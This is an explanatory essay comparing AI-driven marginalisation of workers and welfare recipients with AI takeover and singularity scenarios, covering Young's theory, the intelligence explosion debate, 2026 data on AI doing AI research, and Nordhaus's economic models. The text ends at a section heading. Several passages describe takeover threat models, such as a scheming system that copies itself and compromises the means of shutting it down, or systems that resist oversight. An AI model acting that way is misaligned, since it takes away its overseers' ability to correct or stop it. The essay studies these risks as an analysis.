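# Social and economic marginalisation from AI, compared with takeover and superintelligence scenarios

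## What is marginalisation from AI, and how does it differ from a takeover?

Marginalisation from artificial intelligence (AI) means that many people end up without work, income, fair treatment or a say in decisions because of how organisations such as employers, banks and public agencies use AI. Other people remain in charge, whereas in a takeover AI systems would take control away from humans altogether. Writers on both subjects use terms such as "disempowerment" and "loss of control", but do not always mean the same thing by them.

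### Young's account of marginalisation

In 1990, the political theorist Iris Marion Young named five forms of oppression: exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness, cultural imperialism and violence. *Five Faces of Oppression* (Young, 2014), a reprint of her chapter, describes marginals as "people the system of labor cannot or will not use". Her American examples include older workers who lose a job and never find another, young people who cannot find a first job, many single mothers, and many disabled people. Young thought marginalisation was perhaps the most dangerous of the five, because a group excluded from useful social life risks severe poverty and even extermination.

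Young argues that welfare payments repair only part of the damage. People who live on them often have to accept intrusive and arbitrary rules from welfare officials. Even a comfortable income from respectful officials would leave what she calls "uselessness, boredom, and lack of self-respect", since most activity that earns recognition takes place in organised cooperation with others. That last claim is open to challenge, because many retired people with decent pensions do not feel useless. Young also discusses a guaranteed income together with socially productive work outside the wage system, and so partly concedes that the harm depends on how much of a person's standing comes from a job.

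Exploitation is a different wrong from marginalisation. Young defines it as a steady transfer of the results of one group's labour to the benefit of another. A data labeller, for example, earns very little for marking up the images and text from which AI systems learn, while her employer profits from her work. Because the employer cannot do without that work, she and her colleagues could withhold it. A clerk whose employer has replaced her with software has no work to withhold, and higher piece rates would not help her as they would the labeller. The labeller may also be replaced once software can label the data.

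Marginalisation from AI, as used here, is somewhat wider than Young's concept. It means losing access to useful work, income, services or decisions because a social or economic system does not need you or does not count you. A family whose benefits stop because an automated fraud check has wrongly flagged them is not counted, even though they may have jobs and be useful to everyone around them.

### Terms from the debate about advanced AI

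Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all, or nearly all, the economically valuable work that people do. Definitions vary. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, traces another definition to a 1997 discussion of international security. The difference between "most" and "all" matters because people might still earn a living from whatever work remains. Superintelligence is more capable than AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defines it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills.

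A singularity hypothesis is the claim that machine intelligence will bring a sharp break in the pace or predictability of change. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) treats the technological singularity more narrowly, as a supposed threshold in the development of AI. In a takeover, AI systems seize control from humans against human wishes. A singularity could happen without a takeover if the machines did what people wanted.

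The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. Most of the rest goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the labour share in the United States has stayed near 60% of output for over a century.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or something comparably final. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers the two definitions essentially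 equivalent, because extinction destroys that potential and Ord uses "humanity" loosely enough to include successors.

Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, adds an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but stays locked into a terrible form. A human dictatorship with good enough technology could produce such a dystopia without any machine rebelling. At least in principle, a takeover could also happen without an existential catastrophe. Greaves notes that if AI replaced humanity and then created great numbers of flourishing beings, the result need not count as an existential catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Whether a takeover is an existential catastrophe therefore depends on how much it permanently destroys.

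### Six points of comparison

| | Marginalisation | Takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Choices by firms, agencies and governments | AI systems acting against human wishes |
| Level of AI | Simple automation can be enough | Usually AGI or superintelligence |
| Who bears it | Particular groups, at least at first | Humanity as a whole |
| Speed | Usually piecemeal, over years | Usually sudden |
| Reversibility | Often possible, sometimes only in part | Unlikely |
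| Evidence now | Documented cases | Arguments and possible precursors |

Nobody has to intend marginalisation. Young argues that oppression can persist without a tyrant, through people who are "simply doing their jobs". Automation can work this way, as managers cut costs, engineers deliver the software, and staff lose their work. In the usual takeover scenario, by contrast, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes it, AI systems that can outsmart people pursue goals at odds with human interests, prefer a world in which they have full control, and so disempower the people trying to control them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that a person might still start the process by instructing a system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that less human control would be good.

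The two dangers also require very different levels of AI capability. Australia's "robodebt" scheme, an automated debt-recovery system far short of AGI, wrongly sent debt notices to thousands of welfare recipients. Simple systems can cause narrower harms like this one, but marginalising nearly all workers at once would take something close to AGI. Most accounts of takeover assume AGI or superintelligence, though Kasirzadeh (2024) notes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that some authors think extreme abilities in a narrow field would be enough.

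Jun-E Tan, in an essay published by the London School of Economics, uses a division of AI harms into individual, collective and societal ones. A wrongful prosecution after a false facial match is an individual harm. The same error across everyone with a certain skin colour is a collective harm. Damage to the rule of law or to equality is a societal harm, which affects even people whom no system has misjudged. Marginalisation can occur at all three levels, but it harms some people more than others, and some profit from it. In a takeover, by contrast, shareholders and AI developers would be in the same position as everyone else.

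Bostrom rates risks by scope, from one person up to nearly all future generations, and by severity, from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. Crushing means death or a permanent and drastic drop in quality of life. Marginalisation can be crushing for an individual, such as a 55-year-old worker who never finds another job and loses her house. Her case differs from an existential risk in scope, because an existential risk has to be crushing for nearly all future generations.

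Marginalisation and takeover differ less clearly in speed than the table implies. A worker can lose her job in an afternoon even if the trend behind it takes decades. A takeover that looks sudden may follow long, hidden preparation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which a scheming system could have copied itself many times and compromised the means of shutting it down before anyone noticed.

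Whether a harm can be reversed depends partly on what was lost. A government can repay money it wrongly reclaimed, but it cannot give back ten years of a career. After a takeover, the systems in control would have reason to resist any correction. However, an outcome does not have to be certainly permanent to count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship with about a 1% chance of being overthrown, and argues that this small chance should not disqualify it. The same reasoning applies to marginalisation. If people have no realistic way to regain their place, the theoretical possibility of doing so is little reassurance.

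Documented cases show that automated systems already exclude people, but not that AI will one day exclude the majority. *Unmasking Inequalities of the Code* (Bircan and Özbilgin, 2024) describes the robodebt case and a Dutch fraud-detection system that disproportionately targeted low-income families and immigrants, leading to wrongful accusations and severe financial hardship for thousands of families.

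No AI system has taken over the world, so the evidence can only concern the conditions a takeover would require. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes two such conditions, the capabilities a system would need to escape control and a propensity to use them against human intentions. Evidence that a system has the capabilities is not evidence that it has the propensity. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concentrates on unintended cases in which a system resists oversight and seeks greater autonomy, and excludes systems that are merely unpredictable. It is hard to decide how much weight to give an unprecedented danger on such evidence. Bostrom concedes that no rigorous method yields precise probabilities for it, but argues that this does not make the risk negligible.

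### Relative and absolute loss, income and influence

A group suffers a relative loss when it gets a smaller share of the total, and an absolute loss when it gets less than before. The two can come apart whenever the total grows. Say an economy produces 100 and workers receive 60. If output doubles to 200 while the labour share falls to 40%, workers receive 80: a relative loss and an absolute gain. Their share would have to fall below 30% before they were worse off as a group than at the start. (Particular workers can be much worse off long before that.)

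Kulveit and colleagues make a similar distinction but set a higher threshold for absolute loss. In what they call relative disempowerment, people keep considerable wealth while their economic influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Someone whose salary drops from 90,000 to 60,000 has suffered an absolute loss in the ordinary sense but is still far from absolute disempowerment.

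The measures can conflict, as in an invented town whose main employer is an insurance office with 1,000 claims handlers, each paid 30,000 a year. The office generates 50 million a year, of which 30 million goes to wages and 20 million to the owners. The insurer then automates, keeping 100 handlers at the same average pay, and the office now generates 100 million a year. Its labour share falls from 60% to 3%. The government taxes the insurer and pays each of the 900 former handlers 33,000 a year.

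Ana is one of the 900, and she has gained in absolute terms because her income has risen by a tenth. But the share going to handlers, past and present, has fallen from 60% (30 million out of 50 million) to about a third (32.7 million out of 100 million). Ana has also lost in ways that neither figure measures. She can no longer strike, nobody consults her about how the office treats its customers, and a future government could cut her payment to 20,000. Her former colleague Ben has kept his job on reduced hours and lower pay, but he has gained influence because he now sits on the panel that decides which claims the software may refuse.

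Young would call Ana marginalised despite her larger income. No takeover has occurred in the town, because the insurer's directors chose to automate and could choose otherwise.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies the same distinction to the whole species. Humans might remain numerous and prosperous while permanently losing meaningful influence over where civilisation goes. The paper places human agency on a scale from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence), and reserves "permanent disempowerment" for cases where people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Ana's town does not meet the second condition as long as its residents can vote out the government and expect the result to matter.

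Many people already have little influence that AI could erode. Young observed that most people in advanced capitalist countries take little regular part in the decisions that shape their lives. She used the term "powerlessness" for the position of those who take orders and rarely give them. A person with a steady job can be powerless in this sense.

### Where the two overlap

The term "AI-caused" does not always distinguish a takeover from marginalisation. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises work by Bales (2024), who distinguishes three ways in which a takeover could disempower people. Under domination, AI systems actively exercise power over humans. Under disenfranchisement, they play the key role in determining humanity's future. Under incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get what they want, and the effect on household finances could look very much like marginalisation.

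"Loss of control" is an equally broad term. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reports a distinction between active loss of control, where AI systems work against human oversight, and passive loss of control, where competition or trust leads people to hand over decisions until they can no longer supervise the systems. The passive kind can happen without anyone or anything seizing power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a route to it that begins in the labour market, with firms widely adopting capable AI and people losing viable jobs until they cannot afford to meet basic needs.

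Two better-known hypotheses connect the categories in other ways. Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk is the possibility that many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Gradual disempowerment, proposed by Kulveit and colleagues, is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. Jedlička doubts that either process would unfold as smoothly as its proponents describe, since people who see it coming can organise against it. Other researchers prefer to treat present harms and catastrophic risk separately, and how the two connect remains disputed.

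## What do singularity hypotheses predict about society?

Writers on AI use "singularity" for at least three claims: that machines will improve themselves explosively, that the future will become impossible to predict, and that technology follows a steep but regular curve. These claims lead to different expectations about jobs, incomes and power. Several people who made them expected most workers to become economically unnecessary, even if no machine seized control.

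### Three claims under one name

The statistician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. The philosopher David Chalmers published a more careful version of the argument in 2010.

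In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge mainly emphasised the limit to prediction. He took the word "singularity" from John von Neumann, who had spoken in the 1950s of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. Vinge accepted Good's mechanism, but he called the event a singularity because old models of the world would stop working there. He thought science-fiction writers had noticed this first, because their most careful extrapolations now ended in something they could not describe. He still said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

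The inventor Ray Kurzweil is far more confident about forecasting. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that each advance supplies better tools for the next, so computing and related technologies improve exponentially over very long periods. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he predicted the singularity for 2045, and kept that date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) links Kurzweil's law to attempts to unify biological, cultural and technological evolution, whereas Good and Vinge expected an explosion driven by machines that design machines.

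The predicted speed of change depends on how intelligence grows. Thorstad (2024) calculates in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years at 2% growth a year, or 20 years if intelligence doubled every two years. But most models of an intelligence explosion use hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. In Nick Bostrom's version, from *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. A school system might adapt to a change that takes 20 years, but not to one that mostly happens in the last few weeks of an 18-month period.

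Singularity hypotheses assume that intelligence can be measured in a sensible unit. The computer scientist Toby Walsh notes in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. We can therefore infer very little about society from a claim that a machine is "twice as intelligent" until someone explains what the extra intelligence lets it do.

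### The intelligence explosion, premise by premise

Good needed only a few sentences for his argument, but it contains several separate assumptions. Spelled out, with Chalmers's additions, it goes roughly like this:

1. People will build a machine that is better than they are at designing AI.
2. Any gain in a machine's intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in its ability to design intelligent machines.
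3. This remains true over many generations of machines.
4. The generations follow one another quickly.
5. No shortage, law or other obstacle stops the process.

If all five hold, machines end up vastly more intelligent than people.

Chalmers calls the second premise the proportionality thesis. He supports it with the example of Alan Turing, whose design ability was only modestly greater than an average person's, but who could design a computer when the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also thinks Chalmers shifts from intelligence to design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him but unable to design a computer.

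The third premise makes a large difference to the outcome. If each machine is 10% better at design than the one before, after 73 generations the latest machine is over a thousand times better than the first. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, each machine is still better than the one before, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives an exact condition for a mathematical singularity, in which capability becomes infinite at a finite date. The durations of all the generations must add up to a finite total, and the improvements must add up to infinity. If the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into four years. Even tiny improvements can then produce a singularity, provided their sum has no limit. Very large improvements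 do not produce one if the generations do not shorten fast enough. Real machines will never meet this condition exactly, because manufacturing a chip takes time, but a machine of finite ability could still replace an accountant.

Vinge defended the fifth premise by arguing that every advance in automation offers such economic and military advantages that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first. Events in 2026 partly support this. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI urged slower development in September, and that President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax". However, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of the year, according to a count cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham,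 Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

### Work, income and power after a singularity

Good made no forecast about wages or ownership in his famous passage. He thought people would have nothing left to invent after the ultraintelligent machine, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He didn't say whether "us" means everyone or only the machine's owners. Chalmers was mostly interested in what would happen to human minds, including whether people could survive by uploading themselves as digital simulations.

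Vinge expected automation to replace higher and higher levels of job as the singularity approached, so that truly productive work would belong to "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". He also expected predictions of true technological unemployment to finally come true. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the symposium version of his essay, uses the present tense, saying "we are seeing" those predictions come true. In both versions, mass unemployment is a symptom that appears before any superhuman machine exists.

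Vinge also considered a route to the singularity in which people enhance their minds by connecting them to computers. He had hoped this would be clearly safer than building an independent AI, but came to worry that it would create "a rather sinister elite", because humans evolved to treat competition as deadly. Even in his most hopeful scenario, people who declined enhancement would depend on kind treatment from those who accepted it, and might only appear to be in charge. They would be comfortable but have no influence, which is close to the relative disempowerment described by Kulveit and colleagues.

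Kurzweil is much more optimistic. Thorstad quotes his 2005 prediction that hunger and poverty "will be solved" and that nanotechnology will make almost any physical product from inexpensive information processes. Kurzweil's main argument about distribution, which he repeats in the 2024 book, is that information technologies such as mobile phones start out expensive and unreliable, then become cheap enough for nearly everybody. The argument works well for things that factories or computers can copy, but it is much weaker for land in a desirable city, whose supply does not grow with computing power, and weaker still for political influence. Lower prices also do little to help people whose income has fallen to zero.

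The economist Robin Hanson reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about wages in *The Age of Em* (2016). He imagines that engineers learn to scan particular human brains and run them as software. An employer who wants another good lawyer can then copy one. Since anyone can make more copies, competition pushes wages down towards the cost of running a copy. If that cost is 2 dollars an hour and a human lawyer needs 15 dollars an hour for food and rent, no employer who cares about costs will hire the human. Hanson thinks humans could still do very well as a group, because the economy would grow extremely fast and they would own much of it at the start. But humans without property, savings or insurance would have to rely on charity or the state.

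Bostrom treats two cases separately. In the one that made *Superintelligence* famous, a single project gains a decisive advantage and its system comes to dominate the world. That is a takeover. But he also describes a world of many competing AIs in which no system ever wins. There he compares workers to horses, whose numbers in the United States collapsed once engines could do their work more cheaply. Human wages could fall below what a person needs to live on, and income would then depend on owning capital or on receiving a share from those who do. (The economic models behind this claim come in the next section.)

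The hypotheses predict different futures for Ana, the former claims handler in the invented insurance town, who lives on a government payment of 33,000 a year. If Kurzweil is right, the same payment buys her more every year, and she may end up living better than her old employer did. If Hanson is right, or if Bostrom is right about competing AIs, no employer will ever again pay her a living wage. Her income then depends on whether the government keeps paying, or on whether she bought shares in the insurer while she still had a salary. Vinge's enhanced elite might treat her kindly, but she could not make them do so.

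None of these versions of Ana's life requires machines to rebel. Hanson's employers hire copies because copies are cheaper, and Vinge's elite consists of people. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, one of three scenarios that Anthropic published in June 2026 is similar. In it, humans still set the direction, while companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. This need not put 99% of workers out of a job, since firms might simply produce far more, but very few people would make the remaining decisions about production.

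### Class, race, gender and country

Most of these forecasts describe "humans" or "humanity" as a single group. This is a serious omission in Hanson's and Bostrom's scenarios, where a person's fate depends on what she owns when her wages collapse. Average human income could rise tenfold while a family without shares or land gets nothing. In countries where discrimination kept some racial groups from buying houses or building savings, an economy that pays owners instead of workers would preserve that disadvantage even without new discrimination.

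Differences between countries raise a similar problem. If the machines are in Texas and the shareholders in California, Bangladesh cannot tax either when its garment workers lose their export jobs. Forecasts about the end of wages also leave out gender. Women do much of the world's unpaid care, which never counted as employment, and the forecasts contain little about who will do that care afterwards or on what terms.

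In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) criticises writers on superintelligence for neglecting present differences in power. The physicist Max Tegmark, for example, concedes in *Life 3.0* that people have conflicting goals but, in Grba's reading, avoids the existing inequalities behind those conflicts. Grba is also suspicious of the expectation that technology companies will share their privileges for the good of humanity.

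Grba sometimes overstates his case. He describes the technological singularity as a benevolent merging of humans and machines, which fits Kurzweil but not Vinge, who listed human extinction among the possible outcomes. Much of his criticism also concerns the motives and literary tastes of the people he discusses, which don't show that their forecasts are wrong. His point about distribution is strong. Anyone who promises an end to poverty needs to explain why the owners of the machines would give up part of the proceeds, and falling prices are only part of an explanation. A defender could answer that a forecast covering decades has to be coarse and that today's social categories may not survive a transformation on this scale, but that answer does not work for Hanson's and Bostrom's scenarios, where the starting distribution of wealth decides who prospers.

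### Thorstad's objections, and the replies

This discussion may be premature if AI cannot improve as fast as the singularity hypothesis requires. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines could approach human intelligence, but gives five reasons to doubt that they would then improve that fast.

He first argues that sustained hyperbolic growth is rare, so anybody who predicts it needs unusually good evidence. Rapid growth often slows, as it did for world population. A well-known 1960 model extrapolated from the accelerating growth up to that time and implied that population would become infinite by 2026, but it is actually a little over 8 billion.

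His second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved over 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending (after inflation) in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistor counts on chips, held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry kept adding researchers and money while research productivity fell by a factor of 18. Thorstad compares this to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. Replacing human researchers with AI gives us better researchers, but the remaining ideas are still the hard ones to find.

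The third reason is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous but the last tenth doesn't speed up, the whole process is only ten times faster. The fourth reason is physical limits. The best transistors were already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions. Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

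The best reply, from Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who study the economics of AI, concerns diminishing returns. They argue that growth can still become explosive if AI can do most human work and society can keep adding more of it. More output pays for more machines, which do more research, and this can more than offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* counters that their result depends on several enormous assumptions, including that knowledge gained in one place spreads widely enough to cancel the diminishing returns to adding more inputs. Thorstad thinks diminishing returns leave defenders of a singularity with a great deal to prove, and that Chalmers and Bostrom have not proved it. He does not claim that diminishing returns make a singularity impossible.

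Another reply is that Thorstad addresses the most extreme version of the singularity hypothesis. Growth could keep accelerating over decades and transform society without producing a godlike machine in 18 months. Thorstad accepts that weaker economic claims deserve separate consideration, and his discussion of runaway growth overlaps substantially with Hanson's. He writes that without intervention, a few technology companies could control most of the world economy, and human workers could lose the power to demand even subsistence wages. He thinks the matter becomes less urgent if AI develops slowly.

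That seems right about urgency, but Thorstad's growth objections do little to rule out marginalisation itself. In Hanson's example, a lawyer loses her job to a copy that is exactly as intelligent as a human and costs less. The intelligence Thorstad grants for the sake of argument would be enough for that if it were cheap and people chose to use it.

### AI research by AI in 2026

When Thorstad's paper appeared in 2024, the effect of AI on AI research was largely speculative, but companies now publish figures on it. In September 2026 Anthropic reported on an index of how much of its own research and development its Claude models perform. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that the index runs from 0, where AI has no part in a task, to 5, where it works without any human. At level 4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.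 Claude worked at that level on 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at or above level 3, where AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.

None of it was at level 5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system at that level would identify a problem, decide what work it required, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement. Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages, so outsiders cannot easily check it. The index also does not measure how much faster the work goes, only who does it. A laboratory could give Claude a quarter of its tasks and speed up very little if those tasks were not the ones delaying the rest.

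Anthropic seems to have met this problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at the company now that Claude produces so much code. This supports Thorstad's point about bottlenecks, but if AI systems learn to review code reliably, something else will become the slowest step.

Some evidence suggests that such steps can be automated. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which AI systems reproduce the results of published papers from the original code and data. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the benchmark fifteen months later. The benchmark does not test the harder task of deciding which results are worth pursuing.

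Cunningham and colleagues try to answer the question that the index leaves open, namely whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help researchers find better algorithms. The authors call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up even when nobody adds researchers or computers. (They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time.) In its simplified form, their test multiplies three quantities:

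return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1

One estimate puts the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. It puts the effect of better algorithms at 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI benchmarks. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives about 0.15, so one extra point on the index would have to make research at least 15% more productive.

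The actual effect appears to be smaller than 15% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when estimates of how much AI helped engineers were not conclusively above zero. In a survey for a later model, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, while 15% a point would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they expect the effect of each additional point to be increasing.

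The gap between 9% and 15% depends on estimates of algorithmic progress, which vary widely. The calculation assumes threefold progress a year, but one estimate that the paper lists puts it at tenfold across all stages of training. With that figure in the same formula, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and the test would already be met if the fourfold gain were real. Faster growth in research effort pushes the threshold back up. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that effort is now rising much faster than the calculation assumes. "Not yet" is a reasonable reading of the numbers, but the exact threshold is too uncertain to carry much weight.

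The calculation helps with two older disputes. It greatly weakens Walsh's complaint about scales, because the result does not depend on the units used to measure capability. Thorstad is right that each doubling of computing power adds a roughly constant number of points to the index. But if each point raises research productivity by a constant percentage, linear growth in the index means exponential growth in research productivity. His argument from linear gains is therefore weaker than his arguments from bottlenecks and the growing difficulty of research.

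*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives another reason not to judge by speed alone. It uses a number that works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. When the number is above a threshold, each improvement leads to larger improvements in the next round of development. In this model, a system can cross the threshold before anybody notices an acceleration, and progress can be fast without crossing it. Several companies that share improvements could cross it together even if none of them would alone, so measuring the loop inside Anthropic cannot show whether the industry as a whole has crossed it. As research gets harder, which is Thorstad's fishing problem, the process can later fall back below the threshold.

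Forecasters therefore disagree. In a pilot study by METR in August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that growth in effective computing power, which includes better algorithms, would triple by 2029, and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predictions) gave 8%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance of an AI able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. The two forecasts are about different events, which partly explains the gap between them. Clark's company also profits from the belief that its systems are advancing quickly, although he sees far more of its research than the outside forecasters do.

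The kind of acceleration may matter as much to workers as its speed. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration would probably begin in tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. Programmers could then lose much of their bargaining power while progress remained slow in less self-contained work, such as nursing.

A fast acceleration would also leave less time for retraining and legislation. It has been compared with the "China shock", the surge of Chinese imports that hit American manufacturing towns, where some economists think the speed of the change made it more harmful. A company with a slightly better model might gain far more power than its rivals. Political elites could also gain a temporary surge of power before regulators and courts adapted, and use it to take control of those institutions.

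## What happens to wages and ownership if machines can do all work?

Several economic models predict that labour's share of income would shrink towards zero once machines can do all work. Their predictions for wages differ, with wages soaring in one well-known model and levelling off in another. Wages could also fall below what a person needs to live on if land or energy ran short. Much of the difference in predictions comes from assumptions about how closely a machine can replace a worker.

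### How easily machines replace workers

A bakery can make the same amount of bread with fewer bakers if it uses more machines. If machines become cheaper relative to wages, the owner will use more machines per baker. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage rise in the ratio of machines to labour when machines become 1% cheaper relative to labour. If the elasticity is 1.25, the ratio rises by 1.25%, and the bakery spends a larger part of its budget on machines even though each one costs less. If the elasticity is 0.5, the ratio rises by 0.5%, and a larger part of the budget goes to the bakers. An elasticity of exactly 1 leaves the split unchanged.

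Historically, machines do not seem to have replaced labour easily. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital in the United States is not a close substitute for labour. They compare capital to hammers. A third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands, so accumulating hammers lowers the return on hammers and raises the value of hands. They think advanced AI and robotics will end this pattern, because robots that need no human hands stay useful however many there are.

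### A model in which wages soar

The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, models an economy with two inputs, labour and "information capital", such as computers and software. His simulation keeps the number of workers constant and sets the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs at 1.25. All technological progress is capital-augmenting, so each unit of capital does 10% more every year while an hour of labour does no more than before.

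Capital's share of income then rises towards 100%. Near that point, the economy consists almost entirely of information capital producing more information capital. Because the technology also keeps improving, growth speeds up without limit. Nordhaus found this so surprising that he ran the simulation partly to check it. In the simulation, growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years.

Workers become very rich in this simulation, and by year 80 their wages are growing at 200% a year. When the elasticity is constant and all progress augments capital, wages follow a simple rule:

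wages ∝ (output per worker)^(1 / elasticity)

With an elasticity of 1.25, the exponent is 0.8, so wages rise greatly as output grows, but workers receive a much smaller share of income. If output per worker rises tenfold, wages rise about 6.3 times, and a labour share that started at 60% falls to 38%. If output per worker rises a thousandfold, wages are about 250 times higher and the labour share is 15%.

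There is no dramatic change for decades because, at this elasticity, effective capital per worker has to grow almost 8,000-fold for capital's share to rise from 40% to 80%.

Nordhaus also asked whether consumers could speed up growth by spending more on goods that technology makes cheap. In data on 89 categories of American consumption since 1929, spending instead drifted towards goods with slow productivity growth, which reduced overall growth by about 0.1% a year. In his model, even a strong shift towards the cheaper goods would not produce unlimited growth, because that requires machines to replace labour in production.

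### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus then looked for signs of an approaching singularity in American data, which ran to 2014 or 2015.

| Sign | Result | What he found |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous | Close to 1, perhaps higher in recent years |
| Accelerating productivity | Negative | Growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 |
| Rising capital share of income | Positive | Up by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 |
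| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Positive | Rising, but more than a century from dominance |
| Faulty measurement hiding fast productivity growth | Negative | No broad acceleration outside information technology |

He dates the singularity to the moment when economic growth passes 20% a year. In his simulation, this happens when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. If the trend since 2000 continues, the share will reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Counting back from 2100 at the same pace gives a share of about 40% in 2015 and 45% in 2026. A much higher figure in current national accounts would mean that the trend had steepened, but it would not prove that AI was the cause, since some economists attribute much of the earlier rise to housing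 or mismeasurement.

The paper's conclusion stayed the same through several versions, though its list of tests changed. Nordhaus circulated the first draft in September 2015. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reports that the data rejected four of his six predictions and that the other two implied a wait of a century or more. A summary in *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the paper, lists falling prices of capital goods and accelerating wages where the 2017 draft has the elasticity and mismeasurement. The data showed neither falling prices of capital goods nor accelerating wages. Nordhaus (2021) published the paper under the same title in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*. Its introduction, reprinted in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), calls the conclusion that the singularity is not near "tentative"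 and presents the tests as a source of early warnings.

That caution seems right. The data end years before companies put today's AI systems to work, and one participant in the forum discussion complained that they cover quite a short period. The tests also assume that the economy will approach a singularity gradually. Nordhaus gives an example of an abrupt change. Output per pilot doubles when an aircraft goes from two pilots to one, but becomes infinite when the last pilot is removed. If AI suddenly raised the elasticity of substitution, forty years of stable income shares would have given little warning.

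### A model in which wages level off

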